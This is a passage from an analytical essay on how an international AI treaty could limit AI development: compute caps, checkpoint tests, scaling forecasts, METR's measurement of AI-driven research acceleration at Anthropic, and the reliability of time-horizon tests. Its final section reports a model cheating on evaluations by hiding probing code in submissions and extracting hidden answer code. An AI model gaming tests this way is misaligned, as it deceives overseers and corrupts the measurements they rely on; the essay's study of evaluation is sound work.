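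Under an ability limit, the inspectors have nothing to test on the first day because the model does not exist yet. If they wait for the finished model, they begin on day 100 and may need weeks. By then the company has made the prohibited model, and copying it is easy. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. The company may also be using the model in its own research during the tests. If the model fails, the inspectors can order the company to delete it, but they can only verify the deletion of copies they know about.

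The treaty would then have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Scher and colleagues argue that this needs much more invasive monitoring. Inspectors can tell fairly easily whether a data centre is training a new model, but they would find it much harder to tell whether an existing model is answering customers or designing its successor. A model that can do AI research may also find algorithms that produce dangerous models with less compute, so one late discovery could weaken the compute cap as well.

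This is a strong argument against any treaty that applies only once a model is finished, but it is weaker against the conditional treaty, which also uses compute to trigger early action and only then relies on tests. To justify an outright ban, supporters of a compute cap have to show that inspectors can't judge a model's ability well enough while there is still time to stop.

The argument also assumes that the dangerous model does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence, and their draft lets people keep using existing models. Anthropic has since announced that it had met its research threshold, but partly because of what it expected from future models. Still, states that adopted the draft now would have to evaluate the models already in use rather than rely on a judgement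 from 2025, and a high score would mean a limit on new training had come too late.

### Testing a model before it is finished

Developers save checkpoints throughout a run, so inspectors could test one every ten days instead of waiting until day 100. They could then stop the run when the model's ability gets close to the limit. MIRI's draft and the conditional treaty both allow something like this.

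A checkpoint from the main training run is a raw text predictor. It may know a lot about AI research and still fail a research task because it has not learned to follow instructions or use tools. To test it fairly, inspectors would have to fine-tune a copy of each checkpoint and put it in a good scaffold. Even then, the developer might later fine-tune the finished model better than the inspectors did. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning and similar methods changed test results substantially without any change in the main run's compute, so models trained with similar amounts of FLOP differed widely in ability. This makes checkpoint tests harder to rely on, but it is also a problem for the compute cap, which treats those models as the same.

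To decide when to stop a training run, inspectors also need some forecast of how much the model could improve before the next test. Suppose the limit is a 160-hour time horizon. If the horizon could triple between two tests, inspectors would have to stop the run when the horizon reached about 53 hours. If it could grow by only 10%, they could let the run continue until the horizon reached about 145 hours.

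### Forecasts from smaller models

A reliable forecast would be better still, because nobody would have to create the dangerous model to learn that it was dangerous. Developers make such forecasts by training a series of small models and extending the trend to the size they want. The part of a model's text-prediction error that training can remove often follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces it by the same proportion. If it is 1.0 at 10²¹ FLOP and 0.8 at 10²², the forecast is 0.64 at 10²³ and 0.51 at 10²⁴. A second curve then converts the text-prediction error into a score on a task.

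Forecasting a large model's performance from smaller models can work well. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average result on a set of programming problems using models trained with a thousand times less compute. The average rose smoothly with size, but results on individual problems did not always improve.

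AI research is harder to forecast because a project has many steps and a mistake in one can ruin the rest. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a project right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it finishes 12% of such projects. At 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. A small improvement in reliability therefore produces a large increase in completed research. Small models may complete no projects at all, which leaves forecasters with only zeros to extrapolate from. Scoring individual steps helps only if testers know which steps matter and a model can't recover from its errors in ways they didn't anticipate.

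Research on forecasting gives mixed results even for simpler tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that predictable trends often exist but can change dramatically with the experimental setup, even when the training text and the test stay the same. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which only a minority of the fitted trends extrapolated reliably. It also notes that researchers had not tried the earlier methods on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. Its own method, which measures how well a model predicts the text of expert solutions, can rank models on unseen tasks. Such a ranking could help a company choose between two designs, but it would not show a treaty body whether either design would exceed the limit.

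In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the records of publicly available models and used it to extend the trend in a model's results. Its forecasts of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve, and it also worked on families of models that were not in its training data. That average error would be small enough for many purposes, but a treaty body would care more about the rare large miss, because one false clearance could be impossible to undo.

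Performance on tasks that take many steps can also improve smoothly as models grow. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) tested models on research questions that required web searches. Average accuracy was 20.4% for a model with 1 billion weights, 32.7% with 4 billion and 48.9% with 30 billion. A straight line through the first two results, with size on a logarithmic scale, predicts 50.6% for the largest model, less than two points too high. But one team trained all three models in the same way, and the forecast covers only a 7.5-fold increase in size. A treaty forecast might have to cover a hundredfold increase in compute for a rival's model whose training recipe is secret.

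The studies described here used language tests, programming problems and web searches, which are much easier to score than an AI research project. The results are enough reason not to approve a model based on a forecast alone, but they don't show that forecasts of research ability must fail.

A compute cap also relies on a forecast, because the parties have to believe that models below 10²⁴ FLOP will be safe. But they have already seen many models of that size and larger, so they need to assume only that new models will resemble old ones. As long as training methods stay roughly the same, that is safer than letting a company train a much larger model on the assumption that a trend will continue beyond the scale at which anyone has observed it.

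### Pauses at fixed points

States could combine tests and forecasts by requiring a developer to stop at agreed points and wait for permission to continue. An error in the forecast would then matter only until the next stop. This seems to be the best reply to the argument from timing, but the stops have to be close together, which causes delays.

Suppose a developer wants to take a training run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors test the model every time compute doubles. The inspectors need seven rounds of tests, including one at the end. If each round takes two weeks, testing adds 14 weeks to the run. If they test after every 10% increase instead, they need 49 rounds, which add almost two years. The chips could do other work during the tests, but few companies would accept a delay that long, and their governments would press for fewer stops.

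A pause also leaves a checkpoint that someone could copy. An unfinished model is less useful to a thief than a finished one, because completing it takes a lot of compute. That protection depends on the parties monitoring large clusters, so even a treaty that relied on tests and pauses would have to count compute. The conditional treaty combines all three. It is a reasonable alternative to a ban for a state that could accept a small risk of false clearance, but a state that considers even one such error intolerable has good reason to prefer MIRI's draft.

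### Progress that needs no extra training compute

Supporters of a compute cap concede that it can't stop every kind of progress. Efficiency gains weaken any fixed cap, and users can improve an existing model with better prompts, a better scaffold or more computing time per task, without adding training FLOP. Scher and colleagues warn that the shift towards using more compute on each answer could weaken their proposed agreement.

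Steady efficiency gains would give the parties some warning, but a single discovery might not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A fundamentally different approach to AI might need so little compute that the cap would barely constrain it.

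The draft therefore also restricts research on training methods that would significantly increase general ability or dramatically reduce the compute needed, and on methods for training across scattered, unmonitored computers. The restrictions also cover the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. States would have to monitor controlled research and make it available for review, and prevent prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it didn't advance general ability.

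These restrictions bring back some of the uncertainty that the compute cap was meant to avoid. Counting FLOP is fairly objective, but officials would have to judge whether an idea will "significantly" increase ability before anyone has tried it at full scale. That may be harder than testing a model. Officials could block useful work on making AI cheaper if they interpret the word broadly, or allow an advance as important as the transformer if they interpret it narrowly.

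Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, and a much smaller group is critical to the most advanced models. Inspectors could interview these people, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Large secret projects would probably attract attention, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers pursuing a different approach on ordinary computers might not. If developers adopted better training methods from such work, the tests of models trained below the cap could reveal it, provided the developers declared those training runs and the tests measured the right abilities.

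## The case for measuring how fast AI progress speeds up

A FLOP count or a test score describes one model. Supporters of a third kind of limit would instead measure how fast a developer's progress speeds up, because they worry that AI will improve faster than people can check it. A developer's pace depends on its staff, chips and working methods as well as its models, so testing a model can't show how much it will speed up a particular developer. Suppose two companies use the same model for research. One has 500 researchers and plenty of chips for experiments, and the other has 20 researchers and a few rented machines. The first might double its pace, while the second might gain very little because it can't run most of the experiments the model suggests.

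The quantity to measure is acceleration. If a developer's models used to gain 15 points a year on an index of ability and now gain 30, its acceleration is 2. A developer whose models have always gained 30 points a year has an acceleration of 1.

### How Anthropic defines a doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* already contains a threshold of this kind, as the alternative to the test of whether its models could replace its entire research staff. According to Zinner, the policy counts progress as doubled when a single year brings what would take two at the baseline rate. Anthropic adds further conditions:

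- It compares its pace both with what it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without them.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

The comparison with the fastest earlier progress stops one slow year from making the next look dramatic. The other two conditions exclude a company that has only bought more chips or had a single lucky breakthrough. The threshold also covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect", so Anthropic doesn't have to wait for the doubling to happen.

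Anthropic notes that doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. Faster coding, for instance, does not make experiments finish sooner.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether anyone can measure acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. They studied test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

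METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. When these numbers are plotted against the models' dates, the slope of the line is the pace of progress. METR estimated that the slope since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier slope, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay (2026), a reader who redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, put the recent slope at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15.

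METR's overall judgement is less precise than that interval. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider because the interval covers only the scatter of the scores, and METR also has to allow for errors in what the scores represent. METR may have overestimated the speed-up if Anthropic's early progress was unusually slow, or if the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. It may have underestimated the speed-up if growth has risen again recently, or if the index misses some of the models' real-world effects.

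Estimates of the speed-up depend heavily on which data are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates ran from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4x when it included other companies' models. Anthropic also had three unreleased models, whose training runs finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi points out that without these models, one could argue that Anthropic's Mythos models brought a single step up and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic itself had estimated at least 1.5x about six weeks earlier, and later about 1.7x. A government that saw only a rival's public models could therefore miss much of the rival's acceleration.

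METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Anthropic was using more compute every year, but it had also done so before October 2025. If compute quadruples every year and each quadrupling adds about the same number of points, the line stays straight, and compute would have to grow faster to make it steeper. Inspectors who only watched the growth of training compute would therefore have had no warning that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. However, a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would have prohibited training runs of this size.

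METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. The speed-up also began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. That timing is only modest support for METR's estimate, because a coding tool that arrives in October can't do much for a model that is nearly finished. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

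These findings are a strong argument against relying only on a test of full automation. People still ran the research at Anthropic, and METR heard that most of the speed-up came from AI assistance rather than from AI working alone. A model can fall far short of replacing the research staff while the company's progress doubles. METR (2026) had already objected in May, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, that the company's argument did not account for substantial acceleration before full automation.

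### When a doubling is a doubling

Set Anthropic's earlier pace at 1, so that its present pace is 1.9. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, it contributes 0.72, and staff, data and everything else contribute 0.18. Whether the company is close to a limit of 2 then depends on what a treaty compares:

| What the treaty compares | If overall acceleration is 1.5 | If it is 1.9 | If it is 2.8 | Overall acceleration needed to reach 2 |
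|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present pace with the earlier pace | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| The earlier pace plus AI's contribution with the earlier pace | 1.4 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 2.25 |
| The present pace with the pace the company would have now without AI | 1.36 | 1.61 | 2.06 | 2.67 |

For the last row, the pace without AI is 1 + 0.18 = 1.18, and 1.9 / 1.18 = 1.61. The table assumes that AI's share stays at 80% and that the contributions add together. Either assumption could be wrong, and the 80% figure is a rough guess.

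Under all three versions of the rule, Anthropic's acceleration is below 2 at METR's central estimate and above 2 at the top of the interval. A developer with an overall acceleration of 2.3 would break the first two versions but not the third. Negotiators who agreed to ban "a doubling of progress due to AI" without specifying what the doubling is compared with could each have a different rule in mind.

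The threshold in Anthropic's policy is a doubling of overall progress in which AI plausibly plays a substantial part, so AI need not cause all of it. But the company must also estimate how fast progress would be without significant AI contributions, which nobody can observe once the whole staff uses AI. A company could have some teams work without AI, but few would want to slow those teams down for long enough to see the effect on a finished model.

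### From "less than 2" to "met"

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic maintained that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete task-based tests were saturating, meaning they no longer registered gains in ability.

After comparing the public and private versions, METR thought the public one understated the acceleration. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, only 0.03 below the threshold. This helps explain why METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking otherwise. No available measurement is precise enough to settle a difference of 0.03, and METR's interval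 for its own later estimate was 1.3 wide. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, concluded from its findings that Anthropic had by then crossed the threshold.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to warn investors about risks in its prospectus. In the 26 October version, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

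The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document describing the model's tests and risks) that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner observes that both statements can be true, because the system card's statement is about a single model, while the other is about where the company's research is heading.

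A developer can cross a threshold for how fast AI progress speeds up even if none of its existing models does. A company policy can handle this, but a treaty that prohibits models would have nothing to prohibit. Inspectors could ban the developer's next model, but only before anyone knew what it could do. They could instead ban the models that help most with research, but the same models might do no harm at a smaller company. A speed threshold is therefore a better basis for duties on developers, such as stricter security or a slower schedule, than for a list of prohibited models.

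Anthropic had good reason to count expected acceleration, because measurements take months to confirm it. Suppose the index normally rises 15 points a year and the pace then jumps to 29. The models would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months and 7 points above it after six. If individual models often land 4 points above or below the trend, inspectors would need about half a year to be reasonably sure that the pace had changed. In that time the developer would have made almost a year's ordinary progress, and preparing a thorough review would take longer still.

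However, outsiders can't check a company's expectations the way they can check a test score. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. Being unable to check matters less when a company says it is over the threshold, since it has little to gain by exaggerating in a prospectus. Under a treaty, the disputes would be about companies that forecast they would stay just below the threshold.

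The determination had no immediate legal consequence. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications. Under its policy, the company should record critical AI development work, use AI to look for security threats from people and AI systems, and carry out more ambitious security research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the policy, had promised on 5 November to publish the company's analysis of its progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against the policy. In his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees with many of METR's conclusions but finds it hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

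### What employees report

Asking employees how much AI helps them would be much quicker than fitting trends to two or three years of models. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If these answers are right, a twelvefold gain in productivity came with only about a twofold gain in the pace of progress.

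People outside Anthropic have given lower figures. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that participants thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. Gains in speed can overstate gains in value because people use a fast tool for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Participants put the multiple for value at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR saw tentative reasons to think even these estimates were too high.

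The wording of the question can change the answer. When Anthropic claimed a fourfold productivity gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a precise meaning for it. Anthropic would have to be equally happy keeping its AI tools or trading them for technical employees who work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. According to the essay, a gain that large is very unlikely. An employee would probably struggle to make that comparison accurately in a quick poll.

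In February, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that the risk from its models was very low. METR considered the survey weak evidence because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic also counted a missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

Records of employees' work don't rely on memories, which can be flattering, but they also need interpretation. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that each researcher's output has more than doubled. For example,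 if coding counts for a third of research output in such a model, eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, its estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The estimate, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The index measures Claude's share of the work, not the speed of research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the work that people lead, so the actual speedup could be higher, but the index can't show by how much.

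These measures can still give an early warning, because staff notice a better tool long before its effects appear in a finished model. But they would be a poor basis for a prohibition, because employees who knew that their answers could shut down their company's best model would have a strong incentive to understate how much it helps them.

### Which past to compare with

Critics of METR's finding mostly accept that Anthropic's progress sped up but disagree about why. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that the pace of OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, so its later doubling could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), a year later. If AI assistance had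 brought a second doubling to the whole field, the leading models would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not.

This is a serious objection, and the lower estimate of 1.4x when other companies' models are included supports it. METR acknowledges that Anthropic may partly have been catching up, and suggests that Anthropic may also have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, used public data to check the comparison with other companies. According to Rodriguez, he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

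The philosopher Toby Ord explains some of the change differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and with that jump removed he finds an acceleration of only about 1.4x. If a developer makes 1.9 years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, and half a year's worth comes from a single jump, its underlying pace is 1.4x. dprkay allowed for both a jump and a change of slope and got 1.63x, or 1.69x if the new slope began ten weeks after Mythos became available inside the company. An AI model redrew those charts, so the figures are only a rough check.

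Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, leaving only the test scores visible. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the finding more seriously. Rodriguez reports that METR also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, tests and sets of models, and that almost every version gave a result of around 2x. Shlegeris's reply should make readers somewhat more confident in the conclusion, but a government facing a ban on its model would be unlikely to accept evidence it could not see.

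The causes of the acceleration are even harder to establish than its speed. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring as a cause, and one of those two called it the biggest factor. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much is due to AI. If AI accounted for 40% of the extra 0.9 instead of 80%, it alone would raise the pace to 1.36 rather than 1.72.

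The choice of baseline would determine how fast each company may progress under a treaty. Suppose one company's models gained 10 points a year in the reference period and another's gained 20. If each company had to stay below twice its own earlier rate, the first could gain just under 20 points a year and the second just under 40. This would penalize a latecomer for catching up and give the leader a higher limit because it was fast before the treaty. A single baseline for the whole industry would give both companies the same limit, but a company far below the industry's pace could then speed up several times over before anyone had to act.

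The parties would also have to decide whether the reference period stays fixed. If a company doubles its pace and then holds it, its acceleration relative to a fixed period remains 2. If the reference period is always the previous two years, its acceleration eventually drops back to 1 and the restriction lapses, even though progress hasn't slowed. A fixed period seems better for a limit meant to give people time to check new models, since people don't become twice as fast at checking them just because two years have passed.

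A limit on acceleration can supplement a limit on ability but can't replace it, because even with a well-chosen baseline it would miss some dangerous models. A company could reach full automation at a steady pace, with an acceleration of 1 throughout. A thief who stole the finished weights would have no record of progress to measure.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

A doubling in the pace of AI progress is more dangerous if it leads to further doublings. Suppose a new generation of models makes research 1.9 times as fast, but the next improvement is 1.5 times as hard to find. If the last generation took 12 months, the next takes 12 × 1.5 / 1.9, or about 9.5 months, so progress speeds up. If the next improvement is instead twice as hard to find, it takes about 12.6 months, so progress slows down despite the better tools.

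Before the investigation, METR's team thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and considers the finding a big reason to expect superintelligence within one to two years.

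METR looked for limits in data, algorithms, training compute and compute for experiments, and found none that seemed likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more information. This finding makes further acceleration a real possibility but doesn't show that it will happen. Naam, who makes one of the most detailed sceptical cases, argues that the tests used to measure trends in AI progress greatly overstate how well AI handles the messier work inside AI companies.

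A public record of discoveries might eventually give governments a measure of acceleration that does not depend on a company's own tests. METR's *Notes* describe work by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, who looked for acceleration in public series of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Discoveries are closer to what people care about than an index is. METR has noted that the growth of AI test scores in mathematics has not sped up much, even though AI has helped to solve famous problems. But discoveries are irregular, and a developer can delay announcing them.

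OpenAI has suggested a narrower measure, thezvi reports in *AI #196*. It published how the perplexity of its models, measured after the main training run, had improved over time, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed using this measure to pace development. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Inspectors could measure this at little expense on a secret set of texts, without having to grade research projects. However, perplexity largely misses gains from later fine-tuning, tools and longer thinking, which might account for much of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

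### Limiting speed without measuring it

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the US Congress to set a speed limit on AI that helps build its successors. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The proposal would not require anyone to calculate acceleration. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using newly trained models that advance the frontier, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

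With a 90-day wait, new models could join the research at most about four times a year, each helping to build the next, compared with 26 times for a 14-day wait. The rule would therefore matter most if this loop became very fast, which is when acceleration would be hardest to measure in time. It would do little to slow a company whose existing models kept making progress during the wait.

Anthropic had also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru AI* (Dima, 2026), citing AFP, reports that the company moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google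 had meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

That rivalry is the best reason to put a speed limit in a treaty rather than in one company's policy. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan depends on a regulator that nobody has made trustworthy, and that rules for the largest developers let them shut out competitors. An international rule would have the same weakness on a larger scale. The agency would also have to test what each new model can do, because a calendar would not show which models advance the frontier and so have to wait.

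## Whether the tests measure the ability to automate AI research

An agency that had to decide which models must wait, or which to prohibit, would start from a test score. Getting from that score to the conclusion that a model could build better AI largely by itself, and so speed up progress, takes three inferences. A test is valid for this purpose only if all of them hold:

- From the score to skill at the tested tasks. This fails if the model cheated, had seen the answers during training, or got lucky on a small number of tasks.
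- From skill at those tasks to research work. This fails if the test leaves out part of the job, such as choosing a question or noticing that an idea is going nowhere.
- From research work to faster progress. This fails if something else holds the developer back, such as a shortage of chips for experiments.

Suppose a model makes a training program run 50 times as fast. This is weak evidence of research ability if the model tampered with the timer. Even if the speedup is real, the model may be unable to identify what is worth training, or the company may lack the chips to try its ideas. Tests can also underestimate a model's value to research, because a model that fails a test of independent research may still be a very useful assistant.

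### Four tests of AI research ability

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, consists of seven research-engineering problems. In one, an agent receives a program that fine-tunes a language model and has to make the program run as fast as possible without changing its results. METR had 61 experts attempt the problems, eight hours at a time. When both had two hours per problem, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

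OpenAI built MLE-bench (2024) from 75 past contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. In one contest, the task was to predict how quickly the molecules in an mRNA vaccine would break down. A program compares an AI agent's predictions with the hidden answers and ranks the agent against the human contestants. The best agent at launch scored well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests.

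PaperBench (2025), also from OpenAI, covers 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. An agent gets the text of a paper, such as a study of how fine-tuning makes a language model less toxic, and has to write the code and reproduce the results without seeing the original code. A language model then grades the work against a long checklist that the paper's authors helped write. The best agent at launch scored 21%. On a subset of three papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours of work.

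METR's time-horizon suite (2025) covers a much wider range of difficulty. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the suite's easiest part as 66 single steps of software work that take a person one to 30 seconds. The hard end includes the RE-Bench problems and tasks such as speeding up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024.

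Those scores are now out of date. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have since beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models, and that they reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago. The time horizon has lasted longer than most measures because METR can add harder tasks without changing the unit. This also makes it the most natural candidate for a treaty threshold.

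### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR times its tasks by paying professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, and uses estimates where it has no reliable times. An agent attempts each task six times. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

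METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. If *h* is 16 hours and β is 0.6, the model has an 86% chance of succeeding on a two-hour task and a 14% chance on a 128-hour task.

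The curve's reliability depends on the tasks near the point where it crosses 50%. Suppose a suite has ten tasks of about 16 hours and nothing longer, and the model solves nearly everything shorter. With β fixed at 0.6, those ten tasks largely determine the measured horizon. Five successes put it at 16 hours, six at 26, seven at 43 and eight at 79. A model with a true horizon of 16 hours would get between two and eight successes 98% of the time, so its measured horizon could fall anywhere between 3 and 79 hours.

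Running a model again on the same tasks helps less than running it on new ones. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which was close to the model's horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Six attempts at each of ten tasks are therefore much less informative than one attempt at each of 60 tasks, but new long tasks are expensive to make.

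In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. On the larger suite, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence of where its ability ended. METR now says that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

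### One model, three time horizons

Suppose a treaty prohibits models with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours, about a working week for a skilled person. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. In one case, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

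METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How the tester treats a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Status under a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Legal |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Prohibited |
| Counts it as a success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Prohibited |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks. All three rows use the same weights, scaffold and recorded runs. A treaty that set the limit at 40 hours without a rule for scoring cheating would not settle whether this model is legal.

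Suppose the model solves five of the ten imaginary 16-hour tasks honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, it has five successes out of ten and a horizon of 16 hours. If inspectors leave out the three cheated tasks, it has five out of seven and a horizon of 46 hours. If cheating counts as success, it has eight out of ten and a horizon of 79 hours. The model can therefore be well below the limit or at about twice the limit, depending on how inspectors count three tasks.

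METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense when the question is what a model has demonstrated. The rule is dangerous for a prohibition because cheating lowers a model's measured horizon even when the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. A developer could keep a very able model legal by not correcting its habit of cheating, even though that habit is itself a reason to worry about the model.

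Counting cheating as success overstates a model's ability, because stealing an answer key doesn't show that the model can do the research. Leaving out the runs with cheating can also bias the result, because models have the most reason to cheat on the tasks they find hardest. For Sol, this left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than a year of continuous work.

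The best remedy would be to close the loopholes and run those tasks again. That takes time, and the model may find new loopholes. METR believes the wording of instructions and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so two inspectorates that word them slightly differently could get different horizons for the same model. The parties would have to agree on the instructions and prompts as well as the tasks.

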